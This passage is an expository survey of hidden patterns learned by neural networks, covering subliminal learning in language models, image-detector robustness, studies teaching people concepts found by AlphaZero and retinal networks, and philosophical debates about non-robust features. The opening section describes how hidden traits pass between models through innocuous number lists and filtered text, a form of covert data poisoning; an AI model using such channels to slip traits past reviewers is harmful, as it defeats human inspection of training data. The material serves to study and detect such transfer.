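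A single direction does not seem to explain how skills transfer. Dubiński and colleagues fitted a steering vector directly to the random-network task, and it did as well as the student on inputs like those used for fitting. When they shifted every input by half a unit, the vector explained 11% of the variation, compared with 29% for the student.

Part of the signal can be how often each number comes first in the teacher's lists. Tang and colleagues made new lists by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. The new lists kept 40 to 92% of the effect in Pythia models, but only 5 to 36% in OLMo models. Cloud and colleagues and Schrodi and colleagues both found that shuffling the numbers across lists removed most of the effect in larger models, so order or context must matter more there.

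Anyone could make such a count, but they would have no reason to connect an excess of 087s with owls. Viewers of the CycleGAN map cannot see the texture at all, whereas people reading the number lists can see every digit but do not understand what the pattern represents in the model.

Researchers with access to the original model can recover the trait. Morgulis and Hewitt (2026), in *Subliminal Steering*, used a steering vector to give a teacher its trait, then trained a new vector only on the teacher's numbers. The new vector closely matched the original, and adding it to the model changed the model's answers enough for another language model to describe the hidden trait accurately. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, identified the trait of nearly every student from its weights. They also found that an image generator produced a student's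 preferred animal more often when that student processed its text prompts.

### Signals for one model and signals for many

Morgulis and Hewitt call the relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues the clearest precursor of subliminal learning. In both, a new network learns from data shaped by an existing network, and people who inspect the data cannot see what the new network is learning from. In the relabelling experiment, five network designs learned to classify photographs from images altered with a single ResNet-50, but the number lists used in subliminal learning have a large effect mainly on copies of the model that wrote them.

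The difference probably arises because non-robust features are in the photographs, where other networks can also find them, while nothing outside the model connects owls with 087. That connection is a by-product of how one model stores both, and a model with a different history would probably store them differently. The weak transfer between unrelated models may come from associations that similar training text produces in both.

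The teacher can still pass knowledge about the world to the student. Letter counting has right and wrong answers, and the student did get better at it. But it improved because the teacher's answers moved its parameters in a useful direction, and the same answers did not help Nemotron.

When a signal passes easily between unrelated models, people may also be able to find it. In a variant called phantom transfer, a teacher with a preference for the United Kingdom, for example, answers ordinary requests, and a filter removes every answer that refers to the country. The remaining text also influences other models. According to Feng and colleagues, later work found that people and language models could often identify the preference by reading this text closely, so some of the preference's meaning had survived the filter.

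### Statistical traces of generated images

Image generators leave traces that detectors can use. A camera's sensor adds structured noise to a photograph, and a generator produces a different noise pattern. *RealHD* (2026) reports that detectors improve when they use a measure of this noise. Many other detectors rely on similarly fine detail.

JPEG compression discards some fine detail that viewers hardly notice, so it tends to remove the evidence these detectors need. *DailyBench* (2026) trained detectors on images from one recent generator, Qwen-Image, and tested them on images from seven. A detector called FPD was nearly perfect on Qwen-Image, Nano Banana 2 and GPT-Image 2 when compression was mild. Under heavy compression, it was still right about 81.7% of the time for FLUX.2 and 73.8% for SD3.5. Newer generators are therefore not always harder to detect.

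*TextRich* (2026) tested detectors on text-heavy GPT-Image-2 pictures, such as posters and screenshots. The best detector, NPR, did very well on the original files, but JPEG compression hurt its performance more than the other processing tested. The generated pictures were PNG files, while some of the real ones were JPEGs. NPR could therefore have relied partly on a shortcut, using traces of earlier compression to tell real pictures from generated ones.

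*How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) found a problem of this kind in GenImage, a common test set whose real photographs are JPEGs. One detector's AUC rose by 0.022 after heavy compression, even though compression removes detail. When the researchers first saved all the images at the same JPEG quality, the rise shrank to 0.011, and almost all of that came from one generator, BigGAN.

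Compression and blur do less damage to detectors that use broader properties of an image. In *RA-Det* (2026), they harmed two detectors based on local pixel traces more than one based on a general-purpose image network. *FAIR* (2026) describes a training method that raised one detector's accuracy by 18.55 points under mild compression but lowered it under heavy compression. The paper attributes the drop to the visible 8-by-8-pixel blocks that heavy JPEG compression creates.

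Training on degraded images also helps detectors. *Degradation-Consistent Paired Training for Robust AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) trained a detector on clean and degraded copies of the same images and tested it on nine generators. Accuracy under JPEG compression rose by 15.7 to 17.9 points, and accuracy on clean images fell by 0.9 points.

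## Studies that teach people what a model has found

People who have never noticed a pattern may still be able to learn it. A few research groups have tested this by working out what a model uses, teaching it to people, and measuring whether their judgements improve. Two of the main studies used chess positions and retinal photographs. Professional players of the board game Go have been learning on their own from superhuman programs for about a decade.

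### New ideas from a chess program

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) reports many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and the network's internal activity. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to find concepts that human players lack and teach them to four grandmasters.

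They represent a concept as a list of numbers, v, with one number for each unit in a layer of the network. They started from positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves, because the stronger version had probably learned something there late in training. AlphaZero chooses a move by searching through possible continuations. Schut and colleagues recorded the layer's activity along the continuation it preferred (z⁺) and along others it rejected (z⁻), then looked for the v with the smallest total of absolute values that satisfied

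v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

For plans that work by avoiding something, the inequality is reversed. Keeping the total small makes most entries of v zero, and the few nonzero entries correspond to units that distinguish the chosen plan from the rejected ones.

Many vectors found in this way represent familiar ideas or fit only a single position, so Schut and colleagues applied two filters. The first tested whether a concept could be taught to another network. As the student, they used an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished program on fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on the rest, and they trained a comparison student on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

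The second filter tested for novelty. Schut and colleagues ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network, and found the main directions in which its activity varied within each set. They kept a concept only if the directions from AlphaZero's games reproduced the concept's vector v more accurately than the same number of directions from human games. This removed another 27.1%, leaving fewer than 2 in 100 of the original candidates. Novelty here is a matter of degree, so a concept can pass if human games rarely produce the corresponding activity in AlphaZero, even if a grandmaster could have thought of the idea.

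All four grandmasters hold or have held a world championship title. Each first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and afterward tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody gave them names or explanations for the concepts. A puzzle counted as solved if the grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
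|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural developing square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the black king, then retreated it to the same square. Several moves later, White can sacrifice the queen for a bishop and a knight, which works only because of that weakness. Grandmasters know each of these ideas, but this one had not thought of combining them here. After studying the examples, the grandmaster solved two of four new puzzles on this concept, compared with none before. Schut and colleagues admit that it is hard to say exactly what the puzzles for this concept have in common.

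Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. If each concept is one observation, these counts imply a standard error of at least 0.3, so the gain is much less certain than reported, though still unlikely to be due to chance.

The cause of the gain is also uncertain. The grandmasters had no comparison group, whereas the network students were compared with a group that studied random positions. Seeing AlphaZero's answers may just have made the grandmasters look harder for strange moves, a possibility that Schut and colleagues raise. A second group of grandmasters who studied examples of unrelated concepts would have tested this. The study, which Schut and colleagues call a proof of concept, had only four participants, all from the top of the game, so it also cannot show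 how often such teaching works or whether ordinary players would benefit.

### From a network's cues to a lesson on the retina

The grandmasters could see everything on the chessboard, so their difficulty was in understanding what they saw. In retinal photographs, doctors had never noticed the differences that let networks predict a patient's sex. In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023) tried to find some of these differences and teach them to people.

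Delavari and colleagues trained a network to predict sex from photographs of healthy eyes, then studied it with two tools. One mapped the areas that most influenced the network's answer, mainly the optic disc and the blood vessels. The other altered a photograph to make the network more confident that it came from a man or a woman. The "male" versions gained thick, vessel-like tubes and a sharper optic disc. From these observations, the researchers wrote down 14 measurable hypotheses, for example that men's vessels have more branches.

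They treated the pictures only as a source of ideas and tested the hypotheses on photographs not used to train the network. Nine of the 14 differences were statistically significant in a first set of 100 images. Five were significant again in a second set of 400, after a correction for testing several hypotheses at once. In men, the vessels had more branches, more branching points and a greater total length, and they covered more of the upper outer part of the retina. The area around the optic disc was also darker in men.

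The second set was important because the first had exaggerated the differences. The difference in branch count shrank from 1.07 standard deviations to 0.27, and the difference in optic disc size, which had looked large at first, was no longer significant. All five confirmed differences were between 0.19 and 0.30 standard deviations, so men and women overlap heavily on each.

Delavari and colleagues then tested 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of such photographs. In each of 100 trials, participants saw a man's retina beside a woman's and tried to pick the man's. They then trained for about 15 minutes, with a short presentation on the differences and 50 practice pairs with feedback, before taking another 100-trial test without feedback.

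| Group | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Ophthalmologists | 51.6% | 65.9% |
| People without experience | 52.0% | 66.2% |

Neither group differed significantly from chance beforehand, and both improved by about the same amount. Years of examining retinas therefore gave the ophthalmologists no measurable advantage on this task.

Because participants judged pairs, these scores are directly comparable to the network's AUCs of 0.66 and 0.73 on its two test sets. Participants learned to do nearly as well as the network, but the network was weak and was trained on 3,306 images.

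It is less clear what people learned. If the five differences were independent, someone who measured and combined them perfectly would choose correctly about 65% of the time. Three of the five describe the same branching vessels and must overlap, so the true figure is probably lower. People may therefore have picked up something else from the practice pairs, or the test photographs may have been easier than those in the 400-image set. A group that practised without the presentation would have helped to separate the effect of the rule from the effect of practice. The statistical tests also show only that the features differ between the sexes, not that the network relies on them.

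An earlier attempt was much less successful. Dieck and colleagues' online quiz explained how to use the angle between blood vessels, gave participants 50 practice images with feedback, and then tested them on 50 more. The 210 participants averaged 54%, which is better than chance but far below the network's 82.9%. Ophthalmologists did no better than the others. The top scores were around 70%, but three or four people in a group this size would reach that by luck, so these scores are not good evidence that some people had mastered the task.

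In a 2025 study of eyes damaged by diabetes, Delavari and colleagues used a network's maps to form new hypotheses. They suggest that women may be at greater risk of swelling in the central retina, and men at greater risk of the advanced stage of the disease, but they leave testing this to later research. A confirmed difference of this kind would be more useful to doctors than a way to tell a patient's sex, which they already know.

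### Go after AlphaGo

In 2016 AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, defeated Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. In the second game it played what is now known as move 37. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that AlphaGo had put the chance of a human choosing this move at 1 in 10,000. It also reports that human moves have matched those of a similar program much more often since 2017, when such programs became publicly available.

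Shin, Kim and colleagues analysed 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021 in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023). They used KataGo, a superhuman program, to compare each move's chance of winning with that of the program's own choice. Decision quality changed little for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017. Players also began to depart from known sequences earlier in the game. Before superhuman programs appeared, the first new move in a game scored on average 0.61 points lower than other moves on the study's quality index. Afterwards the gap was about 0.09.

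Players could have produced some of this improvement by memorising the programs' moves. But quality also rose among the 60% of moves that differed from KataGo's choice, and among replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's line. It rose for moves 21 to 50 as well, even though 99% of games have reached a previously unseen sequence by move 21. These checks make it unlikely that players were only repeating whole games from memory. They are weaker evidence against memorising local patterns, because a familiar corner arrangement can appear on an otherwise new board.

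*Computers and chess masters* describes better evidence that the programs caused the improvement. Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to an open-source program, did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. Military service may also have left the soldiers less time to practise. The review cites another study in which the quality of play stayed stable until a free program appeared in early 2017, then rose by about two percentage points in less than two years, with larger gains among younger players. AlphaGo's games against Lee had already been public for almost a year, so players probably gained more from analysing their own positions with a program than from watching AlphaGo win. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) similarly concludes that observing a program's reasoning seems to improve human decisions.

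The timing is less clear for playing style. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly the fate of each group of stones or contested area depends on the others. In professional games from 1980 to 2026, this dependence rose to an average close to that of a strong program playing itself. But the rise began after 2008, when programs were still weaker than professionals, and peaked between 2016 and 2019, so AlphaGo may have accelerated a change already under way.

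People have learned from the programs but still play worse than they do. Cerioli and colleagues found that human error rates in balanced positions rise steadily through the later middle game, while those of programs seem to stay low. According to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, no human has reached a rating of 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero, AlphaGo's successor, reached 5,185. A human rated 3,900 would be expected to win about one game in 1,600 against it. Some of this gap comes from the number of continuations a computer can search, which people could not match by learning concepts.

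### Rules, practice and patterns that may resist both

The studies suggest that teaching works differently for different patterns that people miss. Sometimes a teacher can state a rule, such as "the man's retina has more vessel branches and a darker area around the disc," which beginners can use after 15 minutes. Delavari and colleagues compare this with telling the sex of day-old chicks, a skill that was thought to take years of experience. In a study by Biederman and Shiffrar, beginners who learned one simple distinguishing feature did as well as professionals.

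People can also learn a pattern through practice when nobody can state the rule. The grandmasters probably learned this way, if their improvement came from the concepts at all, because they saw only examples and the researchers themselves struggled to describe what the examples had in common. Someone may still work out the rule later, as happened with professional chick sexers, who had first learned by experience. Go players seem to have learned in both ways, since they can copy a new opening move and also develop a feel for positions no program has shown them.

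Other patterns may be hard to learn through either rules or practice because they consist of too many weak components. Tsipras and colleagues' artificial task, for example, has one obvious feature and thousands of weak ones. Part of the retinal signal could be like this. Yamashita and colleagues' formula combines dozens of named measurements and would order about 78% of pairs correctly. People taught a few differences scored 66%, and the best network scored 97%. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* reports that the features behind the networks' accuracy remain hard to identify, even with heat maps and quantitative analysis.

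But people may still be able to learn a signal made of many parts with practice. Yamashita and colleagues compare the retina with the human face, in which several features differ between the sexes. After a lifetime of seeing faces, most people can tell men's from women's without being able to list the differences. Nobody has comparable experience with retinas labeled by sex, and ophthalmologists have had little reason to pay attention to the owner's sex.

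### What a failed lesson leaves open

A successful lesson proves that people can learn at least part of a pattern, but a failed one shows only that those people did not learn it from that lesson in that time. In Dieck and colleagues' quiz on retinal images, people scored 54%, which, taken alone, would suggest that people are almost unable to learn the task. Delavari and colleagues taught different features, and people scored 66%. Their test was easier because it showed two retinas at once, but 66% on pairs corresponds to about 61% on single images, which is still higher than the quiz result.

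The rule may be incomplete. Dieck and colleagues looked at images that every participant had misjudged. Several women's retinas had one nearly horizontal vein and one steep one, possibly a second female pattern that the tutorial had not covered. In one man's retina, it was unclear which vein to measure. A better tutorial could correct both problems.

People also get far less practice than networks. Delavari and colleagues' participants saw 50 pairs with feedback, while the network went through its 3,306 training images about a hundred times. Higher contrast might also help. Dieck and colleagues processed their photographs to make vessel angles easier to judge, although this reduced the colour differences between men's and women's eyes. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that superhuman models can explain their reasoning in English, so some programs can now teach in words too. Schut and colleagues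 used only examples because generated explanations can go wrong.

Small tests can miss real learning. If studying a concept raised a grandmaster's chance of solving a puzzle from 25% to 50%, the score on four puzzles after studying would still be no higher than the score on four puzzles before about 34% of the time. Scores failed to rise on five of the 13 concepts, or 38%, so the grandmasters may have learned something about all of them.

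A stronger case that people cannot learn a pattern would need thousands of practice trials with feedback, several different lessons, and an estimate of how well an ideal observer could do on the same images.

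## Real patterns, noise or artefacts

The fact that people can learn a pattern doesn't show that it is worth learning. If one hospital treated mostly women, ophthalmologists could learn to recognise the traces its camera leaves in images and get better at guessing patients' sex without learning anything about eyes. The philosopher Buckner (2020) connects the problem of choosing among predictive patterns with an older puzzle about emeralds in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*.

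### Green and grue

In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), Nelson Goodman asked why observations support some generalisations and not others. He defined "grue" as green before some future time t or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far has been green and, since t has not arrived, also grue. The evidence therefore fits "emeralds are green" and "emeralds are grue" equally well, although the two generalisations predict different colours after t.

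"Grue" seems artificial because its definition mentions a time. Suppose "bleen" means blue before t or green after it. People who grew up with these two words would have to define green as "grue before t, but bleen afterwards", so green would seem artificial to them. Goodman concluded that we prefer "green" only because it is entrenched in our practices. On this view, our categories may be a historical accident.

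The fixed version of the relabelling experiment by Ilyas and colleagues gave networks a similarly ambiguous problem. The rules "dog shapes are frogs" and "pictures with a certain faint pattern are frogs" both fitted the training labels, and nothing in the training data made either rule the right one. They gave different labels only on the untouched test pictures, where people would probably follow the shape but the new network more often followed the faint pattern.

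### Quine's reply

W. V. Quine argued in "Natural Kinds" (1969) that evolution helps explain our preference for green. People see green things as alike without being taught to, and animals whose sense of similarity misled them about food or predators would have left fewer descendants. Quine says this sense is presumably a product of natural selection insofar as it fits the regularities of nature, in a passage reproduced in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012).

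Quine thought that science starts from human perception and gradually leaves it behind. Khalidi (2013), in *Naturalizing Kinds*, gives some of Quine's examples. Quine wrote that colour "is king in our innate quality space" but has no such importance in the universe at large. Chemists compare samples by their molecules, and biologists compare organisms by their ancestors or genes. Quine expected each mature science to replace the general idea of similarity with an exact relation of this sort.

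Non-robust features are non-natural in Quine's sense, because an attack can reverse them without changing what people think a picture shows. But as Buckner points out, Quine's reason for trusting the features that strike us doesn't justify rejecting the others. For example, chemists classify samples by molecules that nobody can see. If non-robust features gave scientists better predictions and more control, Quine would probably have accepted them.

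"Natural" can also have almost the opposite meaning, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008), where a natural kind reflects the structure of the natural world rather than human interests. A feature that no person notices could mark a natural kind in this sense. Khalidi uses the word similarly and argues, against Quine, that mature sciences discover natural kinds rather than abandon them. Biologists first defined vertebrates by their spinal columns but now define them by common descent, and the group includes some animals without a spinal column.

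Evolution could fit our sense of similarity only to the circumstances our ancestors faced, so Quine's argument gives us more reason to trust our eyes about fruit than about CT scans. Training also selects features by keeping those that lower the loss, but it usually does so on one collection of pictures and for one task, while human vision evolved in many settings. This difference may partly explain why adversarial training, which favours features that matter to people, nearly doubled accuracy on Mouton and colleagues' corrupted tissue slides.

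Buckner also argues that explanations that refer to features nobody can grasp would be unlikely to provide understanding, which many philosophers consider the goal of science. Such explanations might make up for this by being precise, accurate, consistent with other theories or insensitive to background conditions, but non-robust features are by definition sensitive to background conditions.

### Patterns made by the instrument

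Critics have called non-robust features noise, and defenders have called them real patterns in the data. Buckner argues that some may be artefacts, repeatable patterns that arise when an instrument interacts with the world. The table gives four examples from his papers.

| Artefact | What it can help predict | How it can mislead | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doppler shift | Speed of a sound's source | The source seems to change its note | Motion towards or away from the listener |
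| Lens flare | Position and strength of lights | A shape appears where there is no object | Light interacting with the camera's lens |
| Gibbs overshoot | Where a signal jumps | The signal seems to go higher than it does | Adding up a finite number of smooth waves |
| Checkerboard pattern in generated images | Where the edges of objects usually are | Objects seem to have a grainy texture | The step size a network uses when enlarging an image |

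Suppose a train passes at 30 metres per second while its horn sounds a steady 400 hertz. Someone beside the track hears about 439 hertz as the train approaches and 368 as it leaves. A listener who doesn't know about the Doppler effect could easily conclude that the horn changed its note, but the difference comes from the train's motion, and the two frequencies can be used to calculate its speed. Weather forecasters use the same effect in radar.

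The Gibbs overshoot appears when engineers build a signal from smooth waves. If the signal jumps between −1 and 1, the sum of the first n waves is

(4/π) · [ sin x + (sin 3x)/3 + … + (sin (2n − 1)x)/(2n − 1) ]

The sum of five waves peaks at about 1.18, a tenth of the way from the jump at x = 0 to the next one at x = π. With 125 waves, the peak is 25 times closer to the jump but still about 1.18 high. The peak can therefore be used to locate the jump accurately, but not to measure the signal's height. Buckner suggests that the overshoot could help doctors separate the phases of a heartbeat, but could cause serious mistakes if they used it to set a pacemaker's voltage.

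Even a perfect predictor can be an artefact. While working in Germany, Buckner had visual migraines only when cycling through one forest on sunny days, probably because of light flickering through the trees. So a migraine aura, a jagged blind spot that spreads across the vision, perfectly predicted that he was in the forest. But the aura came from his brain's response to the light, and no one would call it a feature of the forest.

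However, a pattern is not an artefact just because people cannot see it. Many birds have four types of colour receptor and can see contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dull to people. Someone who ignored these contrasts might not understand why a mating display works. Buckner therefore treats human perception as a starting point, but does not rule out patterns because people cannot see them.

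Buckner observes that "artefact" often means an unwanted pattern, so the same lens flare can be an artefact in one film and a deliberate effect in another. Whether a pattern comes from the lens is a question of fact, separate from whether anyone should use it, which depends on the purpose.

### What would expose an artefact

A non-robust feature that helps a network recognise frogs could be an artefact of the network itself, or of the camera and software that made the pictures. The features in the relabelling experiment are unlikely to come from a fault in a single network, because five network designs learned from images made with one ResNet-50.

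Buckner proposes triangulation, which sociologists use when none of their methods is fully reliable. They ask the same question with several methods and put more trust in an answer that keeps coming up. For networks, this means varying the design and the training. But networks can share a fault, and Li and colleagues' results suggest that a real pattern may be useful in only one kind of training. Buckner adds that researchers need some idea of which design choices produce which features before they can know what to vary.

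Varying the networks also does not test whether the feature comes from the camera. A better test would be to photograph the same frogs and other animals with different cameras and save the pictures in different formats. If the feature stopped predicting "frog", it was probably an artefact of the photography. If it kept predicting "frog", it could still be an artefact of something that all the cameras share. Similarly, microphones of different designs beside a railway track would all record the Doppler shift in a passing train's whistle, while a passenger on the train would hear a steady note.

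Another test is whether changing the feature changes anything else. Buckner notes that medication could remove a migraine aura but would not alter the forest. Complex patterns called "interaction fingerprints" may help networks predict how proteins behave. If changing one of a protein's fingerprints made the protein fold differently, that would be strong evidence that the fingerprint is more than an artefact.

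Many genuine signs would fail this test. Covering a measles rash does not cure measles, and moving a blood vessel in the retina would not change a patient's sex. Buckner accepts that the requirement may be too strict for some sciences. The reverse test, changing the object and checking whether the feature changes too, suits such signs better. Zhu and colleagues came close to it when they infected wheat and looked for a change in the light it reflected.

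The most convincing evidence that a feature is an artefact would be an explanation of its origin that predicts when it will appear. For example, researchers traced checkerboard patterns to the step size used in enlarging images and reduced the patterns by enlarging images differently. The CIFAR-10 experiments provide no such explanation for the features that lead networks to classify images as frogs.

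Classifying features would be a first step, and Buckner takes two types from Goh. A containment mixes a useful, robust feature with a useless, fragile one. It is as contrived as the predicate "grue", and scientists could always replace it with its useful part. An ensemble combines many features that are almost useless individually, and it may be worth keeping. Buckner describes the combination as robust, but the combination in Tsipras and colleagues' artificial task is not robust.

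### If prediction is enough

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, uses a more generous standard. A pattern in data is real if it allows a description shorter than a list of every item, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". One of Dennett's examples is a set of black and white bars hidden under different amounts of noise. If the picture has 900 dots, a complete list takes 900 bits. When noise has flipped 10% of the dots, recording the exceptions takes about 420 bits, plus a few to describe the bars. At 25%, the exceptions take about 730 bits. At 50%, the description saves nothing, so there is no pattern by this standard.

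Dennett's other main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules. Some groups of cells, called gliders, seem to travel across the grid. Anyone who follows gliders can predict much of what will happen without calculating every cell. Dennett used the example to argue that beliefs and desires are real in a similar way, because they help us predict what people will do.

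Creatures with other senses could detect patterns that we miss, and on Dennett's account those patterns already exist. Human vision therefore doesn't determine which patterns exist, though it influences which ones we find and use.

Non-robust features seem to meet this standard. Recording which of ten equally common categories a picture belongs to takes about 3.3 bits. A network that is right 43.7% of the time, as in the fixed version of the relabelling experiment, reduces this by at least 0.55 bits per picture. However, a full count would also include the bits needed to describe the network. A ResNet-50 has more than 20 million parameters, so at 32 bits each, the saving would exceed the size of the network only after more than a billion pictures. A much shorter description of what the network learned may exist, and Dennett's standard does not require anyone to have found it. Networks that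 rely on visible features also have to be described, so the same problem applies to them.

A more serious objection is that prediction within one dataset is too easy a test of whether a pattern is real. Networks predicted from knee X-rays whether patients drank beer, and in another dataset the scanner alone was enough to predict hip fractures. Both patterns are real by Dennett's standard. A defender could reply that they are real patterns in how hospitals collected the data, and should not be treated as patterns in knees or hips. But a doctor needs to know which kind of pattern a network has found, and Dennett's standard does not distinguish between them.

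The philosopher McAllister raised this problem about scientific data in general. James Bogen and James Woodward hold that data contain many patterns but the world contains relatively few phenomena. McAllister asked how to tell which patterns are evidence of a phenomenon, and found no coherent answer in their work. Requiring a pattern to hold at other hospitals and in later years would remove many shortcuts, but not those that all the hospitals share.

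Goodman's riddle also applies here, because the length of a description depends on the language. English has a short word for green but needs a long definition for grue, while a language built on grue and bleen would need a long definition for green. Examining more emeralds before t would not help us choose between the two descriptions, since both fit equally well. A network's design and training are a little like a language, because they make some patterns easier to express than others. *Really Real Patterns* (2022) proposes a stricter criterion, based on how hard it is to interpret a physical system faithfully as having the pattern. In the clearest cases, a short computer program would be enough to do this, but what counts as a short program also depends on the programming language.

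### Do different learners agree?

The choice of language would matter less if learners with different designs and training ended up with the same patterns. Huh, Cheung and colleagues propose in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that this is happening. They argue that models' representations grow more alike as the models become more capable, because all of them approach a statistical model of the same reality. Fewer representations work for a model that can do many tasks, and training tends to favour the simpler ones.

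Huh and colleagues compare two models by listing the items each places closest to a given item and measuring how much the lists overlap. Among 78 image models, the more capable ones agreed more with one another. Better language models, given captions, also agreed more with image models given the matching pictures. But the highest overlap between language and image models was only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this score reflects strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement with large differences still to explain.

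Their theory concerns idealised models that learn which observations tend to occur together. For two observations a and b, the similarity of their representations approaches

log [ P(a, b) / ( P(a) · P(b) ) ] + a constant

where P(a, b) is the probability of the two occurring together. Huh and colleagues applied the idea to colours. Arranging colours by how often they appear near each other in photographs gave a layout similar to the one people perceive, and language models gave a similar layout from text. This suggests that human colour perception partly reflects regularities in the world, as Quine would have expected. The photographs are not an independent check, however, because ordinary cameras record three bands of light chosen to suit human eyes.

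The theory also assumes that each kind of observation preserves all the information about the underlying events. Captions leave out much of what a picture shows, and human eyes miss contrasts that birds can see. Even perfect learners could therefore keep different representations if their senses differed.

Later tests support part of the hypothesis. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), Jha, Zhang and colleagues translated one text model's representations into another's without any examples of the same text in both. The translated representations had a similarity of up to 0.92 to the correct ones, where 1 is a perfect match. In *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025), Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues compared nearly 60 models of molecules, materials and proteins. The better models agreed closely on structures like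 those in their training data, even though nobody can see these structures directly. On very different structures, nearly all the models produced representations that carried little information, so agreement can also reflect what the models have all failed to learn.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger networks can score as more similar simply because of their size. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in the overall arrangement of items disappeared. Models still matched in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours were.

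The AI safety researcher John Wentworth makes a stronger claim about people than Huh and colleagues do, who treat them as one group of learners among many. Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, set out in 2021, is that a small summary of most physical systems contains everything that matters far away from them, that many kinds of learner will find roughly the same summaries, and that these are the concepts people use in everyday thought. Temperature, for example, summarises the motion of countless molecules. If Wentworth is right, human concepts are a fairly good standard, because other learners would arrive at them independently.

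In *Natural Latents* (2025), Wentworth and David Lorell give conditions under which two learners' summaries of a system must agree. Once a learner knows the summary, seeing some parts of the system should not help it predict the others, and it should be able to work out the summary from the parts even if one is missing. If both learners make the same predictions and use summaries of this kind, each summary can be calculated from the other.

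Two networks could form exactly the same summary of a chest X-ray even if that summary described the X-ray machine and not the patient. The information about race in chest X-rays is spread through the whole image, so it roughly meets the second condition, but some of it may come from the machine's exposure settings.

It is also unclear how far this applies to faint patterns. An attack changes a picture so little that two models could rely on different non-robust features and still place the same pictures close together. Attacks often transfer between networks trained on similar data, which suggests some overlap in the faint patterns they use. But other networks usually failed to recognise a standard network's late-stage metamers, and the number lists that pass on a preference for owls have little effect on unrelated models. Networks may therefore represent the main content of a picture similarly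 but differ in how they use or discard the rest.

### When people's judgement is the standard

For some questions, human perception is the right standard, even if networks agree on a different answer. For example, a pattern people cannot see may help predict whether a cartoon looks like a cat to them, but it cannot make their answer wrong. Other questions, such as what a biopsy will show, have answers that do not depend on how the scan looks to anyone.

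Buckner argues that adversarial examples are confusing because there is usually no fact about what they "really" depict. This is true of the abstract patterns that a network labels as a bagel or a robin. An altered photograph, however, was taken of a particular object. If that object was a vase, a network that answers "cat" is wrong about what was photographed, even if the added static contains a pattern that is more common in pictures of cats.

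## Judging systems that use evidence people cannot perceive

Doctors who receive a diagnosis from a network may want to know what it is based on. Ilyas and colleagues argue that while a model relies on non-robust features, we cannot expect explanations of its answers to be both faithful and meaningful. A faithful explanation describes what the answer depended on, and a meaningful one refers to things the listener understands.

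### Faithful or meaningful

The two-number example from the theory shows why such systems are hard to judge. The classifier adds 4 times the first number, which people can see, to 40 times the second, which is too small to see. In a typical positive example, (1, 0.1), each number contributes 4 to the total. An explanation that mentions only the first number therefore leaves out half of the evidence, and a complete explanation has to include a number that people can't see.

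A plausible explanation can also be wrong. In the fixed version of the relabelling experiment, every training image of a frog had the label "horse". When the resulting network correctly labels an ordinary photograph "frog", an explanation based on the frog's legs would seem sensible, but in training those legs had predicted "horse". Ilyas and colleagues warn that methods designed to produce plausible explanations can hide the features a standard model uses.

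The claim that people cannot understand features they cannot see is too strong for some features. The average green value of a patch of a retinal image, for example, is easy to understand and to check with software. The claim is more convincing for a pattern made of thousands of weak parts, because a faithful description would be too long to follow.

One reply is to change the model. Ilyas and colleagues think that models will become robust and interpretable only if training explicitly includes human assumptions about which features matter, and they see adversarial training as one way to include them. People often explain a classifier by showing its gradient, the direction of change in the input that raises the score fastest. In the two-number example, the gradient is 79 degrees away from the line between the two categories' averages. The adversarial training described earlier reduces this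 angle to 14 degrees, so the gradient points much more nearly from a typical negative example to a typical positive one.

*Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay on adversarial examples and AI safety, describes a similar effect in a robust classifier of handwritten digits. Large enough attacks on it make changes that people understand, such as erasing part of a 9's loop so that it looks like a 4 or a 7. According to the essay, this suggests that training can bring a network's categories close to human ones. A reader objects in a comment below the essay that adversarial training only treats symptoms and requires trainers to know the correct labels and which changes an attacker might make. Robust networks' labels also still differed from individual people's on about a third of Reznik and colleagues' generated pictures, so a human-sounding explanation of a robust model may be wrong too.

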